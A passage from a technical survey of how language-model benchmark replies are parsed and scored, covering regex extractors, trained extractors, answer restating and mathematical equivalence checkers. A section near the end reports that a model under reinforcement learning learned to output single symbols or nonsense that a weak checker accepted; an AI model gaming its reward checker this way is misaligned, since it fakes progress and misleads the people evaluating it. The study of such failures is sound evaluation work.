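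On GSM8K, the choice of rule changed which model scored higher. Under the harness's flexible rule, Qwen3-32B scored 33.3% and the Qwen-based DeepSeek model scored 85.1%. With the longer list of phrases, adapted for numbers, Qwen3-32B scored 89.6% and the DeepSeek model scored 83.4%.

Letter rules fail on some replies because the models, when asked to choose from A to D, sometimes wrote the text of the option instead, such as "Merton" or "fornix". One Qwen3-32B reply ended with the option text inside a box and other mathematical formatting, and only the bracketed-letter rule identified the intended answer. The exact-phrase rule found nothing, and the longer list missed the final statement but picked up an answer from the model's earlier reasoning. The answer-field rule found the box but returned the option text, which doesn't match a letter. The last-letter rule returned C, which was part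 of a unit of measurement.

*ABCD* handles such replies by searching for the full text of each option when its phrase patterns fail. This helps when the model names only one option, but a reply that compares several will contain several matches, and the extractor must again choose by position. Jo and colleagues point out a related problem with questions that ask which statement is *not* correct. The reply may call three options correct before giving the answer, and a rule that looks for "X is correct" will pick one of those. Their remedy, Answer Regeneration, is the extra "Answer:" step they also used on unfinished reasoning.

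### How parse failure varies by model and task

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured how well their 36 models followed one requested format across 15 tasks. They asked every model to end with "Final answer: X", searched for that phrase and took whatever followed it. The percentage of replies in which the search failed varied enormously:

| Model | MMLU | GPQA (graduate-level science) | SQuAD-v2 (reading) | GSM8K | MATH (competition problems) |
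|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1.6 | 51.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6 | 25.2 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1 | 83.0 | 38.6 | 6.3 | 54.1 |

A pilot test on one task would not have shown how well a model would follow the answer format on the others. Llama-3 70B followed the format almost perfectly on MMLU and hardly ever on MATH, while EuroLLM 1.7B failed to follow it on nearly all MMLU questions but followed it well on GSM8K. Larger models tended to make fewer formatting errors, but the largest Llama model made them more often on MATH than any of the smaller Llama models.

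The replies had a cap of 2,048 tokens, so truncation may account for some failures on the hardest mathematics, but it can't account for most of Llama-3 70B's result on MATH. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also had a language model judge every reply, and its verdicts agreed with human labels on 97.5% of a sample of 3,212. Llama-3 70B's score on MATH was 73.1 points lower with the pattern than with the judge, and 71.5 of those points came from correct replies in which the pattern couldn't find an answer. The model fell 16 places among the 36. Phi-4 14B lost only 1.5 points this way on the same test.

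A low parse-failure rate does not prove that the extractor works. On the multiple-choice tasks, Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points on average and fell about 18 places, but parse failures caused only 0.5 points of the loss. The rest came from replies where the pattern extracted text after "Final answer:" that did not match the key. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute many of these mismatches to wordy answers that technically follow the format. The pattern takes everything after the colon, so a letter followed by the text of its option does not match a key that contains only the letter.

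Other extractors show similar differences between models. In *ABCD*, the main phrase pattern worked on more than 95% of replies from most models, but on only about 70–80% from two DeepSeek models. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) first searched GSM8K replies for "The final answer is", then used a language model to extract the answers instead. The switch raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 43.7% to 75.5% and Gemini-1.5-Flash's by 43.5 points. These models are old, but newer results vary at least as widely.

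### Program code among explanations

When the answer is a program, the extractor has to return all of it and nothing else, because one sentence of English can stop the program from compiling. Models often put code between fences, lines of three backticks that tell a chat window to display the text as code. In *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format*, Macedo, Tian and colleagues (2024) had 11 open models translate programs between C, C++, Go, Java and Python. They told the models to respond with code only, but in a sample of replies, 59% contained other text and only 26% could go straight to a compiler.

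For the full test of 3,820 translations, they first compiled each reply as written. They then took the same replies and extracted the code with a regular expression that looked for a pair of fences. Finally, they changed the prompt so that it asked for fenced code and ended with an opening fence, and used the same expression on the new replies. The percentage of translations that ran and gave the right output was:

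| Model | Reply as written | Same reply, code extracted | New prompt, code extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 18.30 | 1.83 | 33.27 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 18.51 | 0 | 38.12 |
| Magicoder-S-CL 7B | 0 | 43.12 | 43.30 |
| WizardCoder Python 34B | 0 | 15.42 | 43.85 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.28 | 35.60 | 0 |
| Average of all 11 | 4.92 | 20.98 | 31.92 |

Extraction alone roughly quadrupled the average score, but it cut the scores of the two CodeLlama models to almost zero. Those models had scored highest when the replies went straight to the compiler. They seldom wrote a complete pair of code fences, so the regular expression matched only 6.6% of the smaller model's replies and 0.7% of the larger one's. An extractor that passed on the whole reply when it found no fences would have kept most of their working programs.

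Mixtral's zero under the new prompt came from a different mismatch. The prompt had already opened a fence, but Mixtral wrote an introduction and then opened another. The expression captured the introduction between the two fences instead of the program. A reader who saw only the last column might conclude that Mixtral could not translate code, although more than a third of its translations had worked under the earlier prompt.

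Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTransBenchmark*, returned to the problem with eight open models and compared four ways of extracting code from the same kind of reply. The simplest only deleted the fences. The second also deleted lines that began with known introductory phrases. The third assumed that the model had continued from an opening fence in the prompt and took the code up to the closing one. The fourth, their own method, gave each line a score. Semicolons, brackets and programming keywords raised the score, while bullet points and typical openings of explanations lowered it. The share of correct translations (in %) for five of the models was:

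| Method | Codestral | Mixtral | Mistral | Llama 3 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete fences | 23.68 | 15.61 | 4.13 | 11.25 | 8.86 |
| Delete fences and known openings | 53.30 | 21.52 | 7.52 | 17.41 | 8.86 |
| Assume the fence in the prompt | 53.57 | 5.40 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Score each line | 56.29 | 23.14 | 8.51 | 17.91 | 9.75 |

The third method works nearly as well as the best one for Codestral, a model trained for code, but is useless for Llama 3 and Phi-3. An evaluator who developed it on Codestral would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Scoring each line gave the best result for all eight models, but it beat the list of known openings by only 0.5 to 3.0 points, so most of the benefit came from removing a few predictable sentences.

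Similar faults affect tests in which models write new programs. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) tested Dream 7B on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and got a result around 8% below the one Dream's developers had reported. The model sometimes put its code in code fences, which the standard scoring script did not remove. Extracting the code reduced the difference to less than 2%.

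Asking for the program in a structured format such as JSON removes the fences but adds another source of error. JSON represents a line break inside a string as `\n`. If the model also escapes the backslash, the decoded program contains the literal characters `\n` instead of line breaks, and Python can't run it. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that pass rates fall almost to zero unless the extractor corrects this. Its extractor also records the method it used on each reply, so the researchers can check later whether a failed program was wrong or only badly extracted.

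## Using a second model to read the answer

A language model can read many phrasings that a regular expression misses, so evaluators often use a second model to read the first model's replies. The cheapest way is to keep the regular expressions and call the second model only when they find no answer. *Promptception* (2025), a study of how prompt wording affects models that accept images, used GPT-4o mini this way.

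Other methods replace the hand-written rules altogether. xFinder is a model trained to extract the answer. Answer Regeneration has the tested model restate its answer in a short form. BERT-as-a-Judge compares the whole reply with the answer key and returns "correct" or "incorrect" without extracting an answer.

### A model trained to extract answers

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, collected replies from more than ten models to questions from 19 datasets. Each reply's label was the answer a person would take from it. GPT-4 labelled the 26,900 training replies twice, with different prompts, and people relabelled every mathematics reply and every reply on which the two labels differed. People labelled all the test replies. Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned 19 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model takes the question, the reply and the allowed answers as input, and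 outputs one of those answers or "[No valid answer]".

They define the answer as the option in the sentence that states the model's conclusion. If several sentences qualify, the one after the reasoning counts. If several qualify and the reply contains no reasoning, the right output is "[No valid answer]".

On 4,482 replies to questions from 11 new datasets, the smallest xFinder extracted the right answer 93.4% of the time and an 8-billion-parameter version 95.2%. The best set of regular expressions was right 74.4% of the time, and GPT-4 with a suitable prompt 69.6%. The difference in marks was smaller, because many extraction errors don't change the mark. The smallest xFinder led to the right mark for 97.5% of replies, compared with 88.7% for the same regular expressions. If the key is B and the model chose A, for example, the reply is still correctly marked wrong when the extractor returns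 D.

Running the smallest xFinder on 800 replies cost about 2 cents, while using GPT-4 cost about $5. How much xFinder helps depends on the rule it replaces. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, the regular expressions of three evaluation frameworks gave scores of 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2%. xFinder gave 80.2%, so users of the first framework would have gained nothing by switching.

### Asking the model to state its answer again

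Answer Regeneration needs no trained extractor. Jo and colleagues let a reasoning model reply as usual, then switch off its reasoning mode and give it the original prompt, its full reply and the word "Answer:". On multiple-choice tests, they select the option that the model gives the highest probability of coming next. On other tests, the model writes a short answer that a simple rule can parse.

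They compared this with whichever of their extraction rules gave each model its highest score (in %):

| Model | MMLU, best rule | MMLU, restated | GSM8K, best rule | GSM8K, restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1 | 87.1 | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8 | 85.0 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1 | 83.3 | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.8 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 77.6 | 80.7 | 85.8 | 91.1 |

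The gains on MMLU range from 1.2 to 5.0 points. They would be larger for an evaluator who used one rule for all five models, because no single rule was best for all of them. The method requires a second call for every question, in which the model processes all of its reasoning again but generates very little new text.

Jo and colleagues tested whether the restated answers are more accurate readings of the replies, since a higher score does not prove this. They took 300 MMLU replies on which the rule and the restatement disagreed, and hand-labelled the answer that each reply's reasoning supported. The restated answers matched these labels far more often than the extracted ones. In a similar check on GSM8K, the restated answer was right in 16.3% of the disagreements and the extracted one in 6.1%, so neither was right in most of them.

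They also point out that restating ranked the three Qwen3 models by size. This is weak support for restating, since an evaluator who accepts a method because it gives the expected ranking can't then use it to test that expectation.

### A classifier that compares the reply with the key

BERT-as-a-Judge combines extraction, normalisation and comparison in one step. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a large model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, mark about a million replies as correct or incorrect. They used these marks to train EuroBERT, a text classifier with 210 million parameters. The classifier takes the question, the reply and the answer key, and marks the reply correct if it estimates the probability of correctness to be above 0.5.

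Training took about 20 GPU hours, and marking one reply takes about 0.2 seconds on a laptop processor. A tenth of the training data, which needs only two GPU hours, was enough for multiple-choice and mathematics tests. The table gives the percentage of replies for which each method agreed with Nemotron's mark:

| Type of test | Regular expression | Regular expression, classifier as fallback | Classifier | Classifier without the question |
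|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 90.5 | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| Reading a passage | 73.0 | 75.2 | 89.2 | 84.2 |
| Mathematics | 87.3 | 89.9 | 93.9 | 93.9 |

Using the classifier only as a fallback lost most of the benefit, because the classifier never runs when the parser extracts the wrong text or an answer that doesn't match the key. The setup in *Promptception* has the same weakness.

Specialised training mattered more than size. A Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with Nemotron on 50.2% of MMLU replies before training on the same data as the classifier, and on 94.3% afterwards.

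These figures measure agreement with another model, whose own marks matched human labels 97.5% of the time. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues show how to correct for the rest. Let A_S be a method's accuracy against the model's marks, A_H its accuracy against human marks, and ρ the rate at which the model and people agree. With only two possible marks, a method matches the human mark either when it agrees with a correct Nemotron mark or when it disagrees with an incorrect one:

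A_H = ρ · A_S + (1 − ρ) · (1 − A_S)

For the classifier on multiple-choice tests, this gives 0.975 × 0.977 + 0.025 × 0.023 = 95.3%. The formula assumes that the classifier's errors are unrelated to Nemotron's, which is doubtful because the classifier learned from Nemotron. Even if it had copied all of Nemotron's errors, its accuracy would be 97.7 − 2.5 = 95.2%.

### Agreement with human readers

Molfese and colleagues tested xFinder independently. They ran their eight small models on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions, with four prompt styles. The first gave only the question and options, the second asked for reasoning followed by "Answer: X", the third asked for "Answer: X" alone, and the fourth showed five worked examples.

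Molfese and colleagues took their 1,000 hand-labelled replies from these runs, 250 for each style. The four annotators did not see the answer key or the model's name, and all of them labelled the same 200 replies so that agreement between them could be measured.

They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. If two readers agree on a share p_o of the replies and would agree on a share p_e by chance, then κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). Multiplied by 100, the results were:

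| Method | Question only | Reasoning, then "Answer: X" | "Answer: X" alone | Worked examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 92.5 |
| Probability scoring | 74.7 | not tested | 94.1 | 90.4 | 86.4 |
| xFinder-Llama (8 billion) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| xFinder-Qwen (0.5 billion) | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 95.2 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 98.5 |

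When the prompt required a fixed format or showed examples, xFinder was hardly better than the 18 regular expressions. It helped most when models wrote at length, although its agreement with people also fell there. When models reasoned before answering instead of writing only "Answer: X", agreement fell by 8.7 points for xFinder-Llama, 13.6 for the regular expressions and only 1.7 for human readers. Probability scoring did worst on unrestricted replies because it takes the most probable letter before the model has written anything.

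The choice of extractor changed some models' scores much more than others'. With reasoning, Llama-2-7B scored 37.7% under the regular expressions and 43.7% under xFinder, while Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 75.2% to 75.8%. Some of these gains may be undeserved, because in most disagreements between xFinder and the annotators, xFinder had returned an option for a reply that the annotators considered invalid.

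### When the extractor answers the question

The annotators found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 replies, and half of these came from the prompt that asked for reasoning. The most common fault was self-contradiction, which occurred in 23 replies. One contained the statement that most Venus figurines come from Europe but ended with "Answer: B. Africa".

To test such cases on a larger scale, Molfese and colleagues had Gemini-1.5-Flash produce two sets of faulty replies and checked them by hand, keeping 1,000 of each. In the first set, the reasoning supports one option but the stated answer is another. In the second, the reply argues for several options. xFinder-Llama returned "[No valid answer]" for 1.9% of the first set and 10.9% of the second. xFinder-Qwen did so for 0.6% and 0.9%.

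The result on the first set depends partly on how the answer is defined. Under Yu and colleagues' rule, the conclusion after the reasoning counts as the answer, even if the reasoning supports a different one. An evaluator could reasonably prefer this rule, since the conclusion is the answer a user would have received. The result on the second set is harder to excuse, because a reply that endorses several options has no single conclusion to extract.

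Molfese and colleagues suspected that xFinder sometimes answered the question instead of reading the reply. They gave it three artificial replies that listed all the options without choosing one, so that every option it returned was an error. The results on MMLU-Redux were (in %):

| Artificial reply | xFinder-Llama returned an option | Of these, matched the key | xFinder-Qwen returned an option | Of these, matched the key |
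|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the options and calls the correct one "quite straightforward to identify" | 58.9 | 68.2 | 45.7 | 29.3 |
| The same in other words | 54.0 | 69.6 | 43.2 | 28.0 |
| "The correct option is:" and then all the options | 15.3 | 74.8 | 96.9 | 23.1 |

Random guessing would match the answer key about 25% of the time. xFinder-Qwen did little better, but xFinder-Llama was evidently solving many of the questions. On ARC, a science test, up to 89.9% of the options it returned were correct.

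Extracting an option from an invalid reply raises scores because strict accuracy gives such replies no credit. Suppose a share u of replies has no valid answer, the extractor returns an option for a share r of those, and a share c of these options matches the key. The score then rises by u × r × c. With reasoning, u was 29 out of 250, or 11.6%. If xFinder-Llama treated real invalid replies like the first artificial one, it would add 0.116 × 0.589 × 0.682, or about 4.7 points. xFinder-Qwen would add about 1.6. Real replies will give different figures, but under this formula models with many invalid replies gain most, and an extractor with more knowledge can inflate scores more.

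*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) also reports that small models, when asked to extract an answer, often inferred the correct one from their own knowledge instead. The researchers went back to a list of 12 regular expressions, but extraction errors were still common.

A model that sees the key may also mark answers by its own knowledge instead. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct keys with wrong ones and told 13 models to mark answers by the key supplied. On science questions with randomly chosen wrong keys, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mainly because it rejected answers that matched the new key. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, but larger models in the same family were not reliably better. This matters most when a key is outdated or deliberately fictional.

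Withholding the question makes it harder for the second model to solve the problem itself. Without the question, BERT-as-a-Judge was just as accurate on mathematics but lost 0.4 points on multiple-choice tests and 5 points on reading tests.

### Whether a restated answer is the original one

In Answer Regeneration, the tested model itself may answer the question again. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that a restated answer can differ from one the model has already stated explicitly. If the reasoning in a reply supports C but the reply ends "the answer is B", the model may well write C after "Answer:", and the benchmark would then credit an answer that no user would have seen.

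Jo and colleagues tried other models for the restating step. When Qwen3-0.6B read the reasoning of Qwen3-32B and restated the answers, the MMLU score was 86.3%, compared with 87.1% when Qwen3-32B restated its own answers. The small model must have taken most of the answers from the text, since even Qwen3-8B scores only 72.2% on MMLU without reasoning.

The result was different for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons less well. It scored 68.8% when it restated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B restated them. Qwen3-8B may have read the reasoning better or supplied its own answers. Jo and colleagues recommend using the tested model for both steps, which keeps out other models' knowledge but still gives the tested model a second attempt.

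The check on 300 disagreements doesn't settle whether restating an answer changes it, because the results leave out replies that gave no definite answer or gave several. A restated answer is most likely to be a new one for those replies. When a reply contains a clear conclusion, restating it seems to be a mostly reliable way to read it. An evaluator can save both the original reply and the restated answer, and report how often the restated answer contradicts an explicit one.

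### Checking a model-based reader against people

A model that works well in one set-up may fail in another. Jo and colleagues used two of their reasoning models to grade 100 answers each on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Qwen3-32B rejected 43 of the 51 answers that people accepted, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B accepted 64 of the 70 that people rejected. Evaluators therefore need to have replies from their own models and prompts labelled by people who cannot see the answer key.

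The sample that people check has to include replies marked correct. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used regular expressions with GPT-4o mini as a fallback, and people agreed with the extracted answers for 98.7% of 1,280 replies. But for eight of the nine benchmarks, they reviewed only replies marked wrong or unreadable. This review can find correct answers that the extractor missed, but not wrong answers that it marked correct.

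The sample also has to be large enough. *LogicSkills* (2026), a test of formal reasoning, reports an extraction accuracy of 98–99% based on 100 replies. A person reviewed the five that an initial check had flagged and ten of the others. If one in ten of the unflagged replies had contained an error, a random sample of ten would have included none of them about 35% of the time.

Overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a reader recognises invalid replies. In Molfese and colleagues' sample, an extractor that never returned "[No valid answer]" could still have agreed with people on 94.2% of replies. Evaluators should therefore report separately how many invalid replies the reader recognises. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reader with a third mark, "invalid", for replies that are truncated, endlessly repetitive or refusals. Their list doesn't include self-contradiction,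 the most common fault in Molfese and colleagues' sample, so a high score on the listed faults would not show that the reader can handle it. A test set for self-contradiction needs contradictory replies, and some that list every option without choosing one.

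## Deciding when two mathematical answers are the same

If the answer key says 1/2 and the extractor correctly returns "0.5", a string comparison still marks the reply wrong. Dropping dollar signs and trailing zeros is enough for most of GSM8K, where every answer is a number, but not for MATH, whose answers include roots, sets, intervals and matrices. Models usually write these in LaTeX, a typesetting language that has several ways to write the same thing.

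| Type | Key | Equally correct reply | What the checker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | `\frac{1}{2}` | `\dfrac{1}{2}` or 0.5 | Both commands print a fraction, and 1 divided by 2 is 0.5 |
| Set | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} | How to combine sets, and that order does not matter |
| Interval | (−3, ∞) | x > −3 | An inequality can describe an interval |
| Matrix | entries in round brackets | the same entries in square brackets | Only the entries and their positions count |
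| Percentage | 1 | 100% | The sign divides by 100 |
| Unit | 3 hours | 180 minutes | How to convert units |
| Angle | 90° | 0.5π | How to convert degrees to radians |

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the last two pairs to show how hard it is to write a complete set of rules.

Whether two answers are equivalent can also depend on the question. If a question asks for a percentage and the answer key is 25, a checker that converts "25%" to 0.25 will reject this correct reply unless it tries both 25 and 0.25. If a question asks the model to simplify 12/36, a checker that tests only for equal value will accept 12/36 copied from the question.

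### From text to expressions

A symbolic checker extracts the model's answer, converts it and the reference answer into mathematical expressions, and compares the two. Many checkers use SymPy, a Python algebra library, to do the conversion. Once SymPy has stored 7√(1/2) as 7 multiplied by a square root, the original spacing and choice of LaTeX command no longer affect the comparison.

A checker can test whether two expressions are equal by subtracting one from the other and seeing whether the difference simplifies to zero. It can also calculate both as decimals and accept a small difference. This helps with pairs such as 7√(1/2) and 7√0.5, which both come to about 4.9497. Sets and matrices need their own rules because the checker has to compare them element by element.

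### The Math-Verify rescoring

The second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used a harder mathematics test, MATH-Hard, which consists of 1,324 problems from the top difficulty level of MATH. The prompt included five worked examples, and models had to copy their closing sentence: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The evaluator extracted the text in place of [ANSWER], converted it with SymPy and compared it with the answer key.

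In July 2024, a user named invalid-access asked in the thread *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM* why Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had scored only 2.72%. With help from Meta, the model's developer, the maintainers had found a parsing fault. They extracted the answers again from the stored replies, and a later thread by MaziyarPanahi, *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, gives the model's score as 31%.

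That repair did not fix everything. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at all three stages, including these:

| Stage | Text or comparison | Old evaluator | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's `\frac{1}{9}`" | found nothing | 1/9 |
| Conversion | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | found nothing | two open intervals, joined |
| Comparison | 1/3 and 0.333333 | different | equal |

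The old evaluator could also convert only part of an answer. For example, it reduced "2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0", the equation of a plane, to 0.

In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the evaluator with its own checker, Math-Verify, and rescored all 3,751 submitted models. The replacement took three lines of code. On average, a model gained 4.66 points, or 61 more problems marked correct. The average gain was 8.27 points on the algebra problems, which often have sets as answers. A few models gained nearly 90 points on a single subject.

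The gains varied widely between models. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because those models usually put the answer inside `\boxed{}`, which the old evaluator could not read. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Hugging Face had first noticed the problem because Qwen's scores were far below those its developers reported. In the new top 20 for mathematics, Nvidia's AceMath models took the highest places and models derived from Qwen took nearly all the rest. The top four models in the overall ranking did not change, but many others rose by 200 places or more. Hugging Face has since closed the leaderboard.

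A similar problem occurred in a newer paper, *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026). It used a language model to improve the prompts of smaller models, and asked for each answer as `\boxed{}` inside a JSON object. In two of five runs on MATH, Qwen 2.5-7B wrote two backslashes before "boxed" instead of one. The parser did not recognise this, so the score fell almost to zero although many of the answers were right.

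The documentation for Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* claims the highest accuracy for the checker, based on a comparison in which EleutherAI's harness gives a score of 8.02%, Qwen's evaluator 12.88% and Math-Verify 13.28%. A higher score is weak evidence of accuracy, since a checker that accepted every reply would give the highest score. Judging a checker requires knowing how often it rejects correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

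### Correct answers that checkers reject

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured the first kind of error without needing anyone to label replies. Xin took 4,990 answer keys and rewrote them in ways that could not change their value, such as replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac` or adding a full stop. Any checker that rejected a rewritten key had made a mistake. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it claims to handle:

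| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Largest cause of failure | Share of its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String rules from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | White space and punctuation | 50.3% |
| Exact match, then numbers, then SymPy | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions | 52.0% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | White space and punctuation | 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions only | 53.8% | White space and punctuation | 74.1% |

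The string rules rank first partly because they are meant to handle fewer cases. They rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, but Xin did not count these rejections as errors. With those cases included, the string rules would have accepted about 87%, about the same as the SymPy-based checker. That checker never rejected a correct answer and failed only by crashing or running out of time. A harness that treats a crash as a wrong answer would hide this difference.

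Most of Math-Verify's failures came from white space and punctuation rather than mathematics. It accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. Without these errors, the LaTeX version would have accepted about 98.6% of the rewrites. The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs, so identifying the checker requires naming the setting as well as the library.

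These percentages do not show how much a benchmark score would change, because models do not produce every kind of rewrite equally often. A harness may also remove a final full stop before passing the answer to the checker. Huang and colleagues instead tested 8,000 real replies to problems from four mathematical datasets. They had GPT-4o label the replies, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample (a kappa of 0.93).

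A checker's precision is the share of its accepted answers that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. On replies from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, three rule-based checkers all had a precision above 99%, but their recall averaged 86% and fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, Math-Verify's recall was 47%.

Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only the stronger models can solve, because the rules often mark correct answers to these problems as wrong. A rule-based checker may therefore understate a better model's lead.

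Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that 38.5% of 226,000 replies rejected in one audit were correct. The audit comes from *TinyV* (2025), a study of how rejecting correct answers affects training. The percentage counts only rejected replies, so it is not the share of all correct answers that the checker missed.

### Wrong answers that checkers accept

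Rules accept wrong answers much less often, but a numerical tolerance can make them do so systematically. One of Xin's checkers accepted any number within 0.01% of the key, so it rejected 501 when the key was 500 but accepted 10,001 when the key was 10,000. When Xin changed whole-number answers by one, this checker rejected every wrong answer if the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one if the key was 10,000 or more. Its overall error rate of 16.0% therefore depends only on how many of the test's keys were that large. The other three checkers rejected all the wrong answers.

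Language models used as checkers can recognise unusual forms of a correct answer, but they often accept wrong answers too. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. By contrast, in another study, a version of AceMath trained to score answers accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

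A short formula shows how these errors affect a benchmark. Let a be the model's true accuracy, ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that the checker rejects and ρ⁺ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured accuracy is

m = (1 − ρ⁻) · a + ρ⁺ · (1 − a)

If two models really solve 60% and 80% of the problems, the error rates from MATH-500 imply that the rule would give them 53.8% and 71.7%, and the language model would give them 63.7% and 73.8%. The language model would halve the 20-point gap, even though its scores look plausible. When the error rates are the same for both models, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by 1 − ρ⁻ − ρ⁺. If one model writes its answers in a form that the checker can't read, its ρ⁻ is higher, and the checker may even rank the models in the wrong order.

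Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of checker by applying a rule first, then using a small language model to check every answer the rule had rejected. This raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%. Unlike the fallbacks described earlier, this one also catches correct answers that the rule extracted but failed to match.

Some models used as checkers accept replies that contain no answer. Huang and colleagues tested such replies on 471 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 44.4% of those consisting of an empty symbol such as "{", while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4%. Checkers trained to give a verdict without writing out their reasoning were the hardest to fool.

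Ordinary benchmarks contain few replies like this, but a model in training can discover them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each problem, a checker scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. When Huang and colleagues trained a model with a fine-tuned checker, the checker's scores rose sharply after about 450 steps. GPT-4o's scores for the same model did not rise at that point and later fell steeply. The model had learned to write a single symbol or long strings of nonsense.

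### Training gains that may come from the format

The formula also shows how a model's score can rise without its mathematics improving. Training can raise a, the share of problems the model solves, but it can also lower ρ⁻ by teaching the model to write answers that the checker can parse. Base models are especially likely to benefit in this way because they have not been trained to follow formatting instructions.

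*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, repeated many times. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as high as after training on 1,209 problems. Many different problems worked as the single example. One of them, about the wind on a sail, had an imprecise answer key, which gave 12.8 instead of the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.70. Before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 attempts.

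Wang and colleagues tested the format explanation themselves. They trained the model again, rewarding every reply from which the checker could extract an answer, correct or not. In their NeurIPS abstract, they put the improvement "beyond format correction" at 8.6 points, which leaves 29.0 of the 37.6 points, or about 77%, for the format. Across six benchmarks, the format accounts for 11.1 of 18.1 points. They found that it also explains a large part of the gain from training on the full set of problems.

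These figures may overstate how many correct answers the scoring missed, because training with a reward for format can also change other aspects of a model's replies. Having people or a high-recall checker grade the untrained model's stored replies would test this more directly.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Wang and colleagues, and argued that most had reported scores that were much too low for the models before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model's score was lower than the one others had measured for the same model before training. The possible causes they list include poor answer parsing, unsuitable prompts, sampling settings and low token limits.

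Many of the higher figures came from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, who tested many models with one set-up and a checker similar to Math-Verify. Their scores for untrained models on MATH-500 (in %) are well above those of Wang and colleagues:

| Model | Untrained, Wang and colleagues | Trained on one problem, Wang and colleagues | Untrained, Hochlehnert and colleagues |
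|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 73.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 79.4 | 64.3 |

With the higher starting points, the gains would shrink from 37.6 to 21.9 points and from 28.4 to 15.1. But Chandak and colleagues compared published figures from two set-ups without running the trained models again, and a better evaluation might raise those models' scores too. Their analysis shows that the size of the gains is uncertain, but not that the gains are false.

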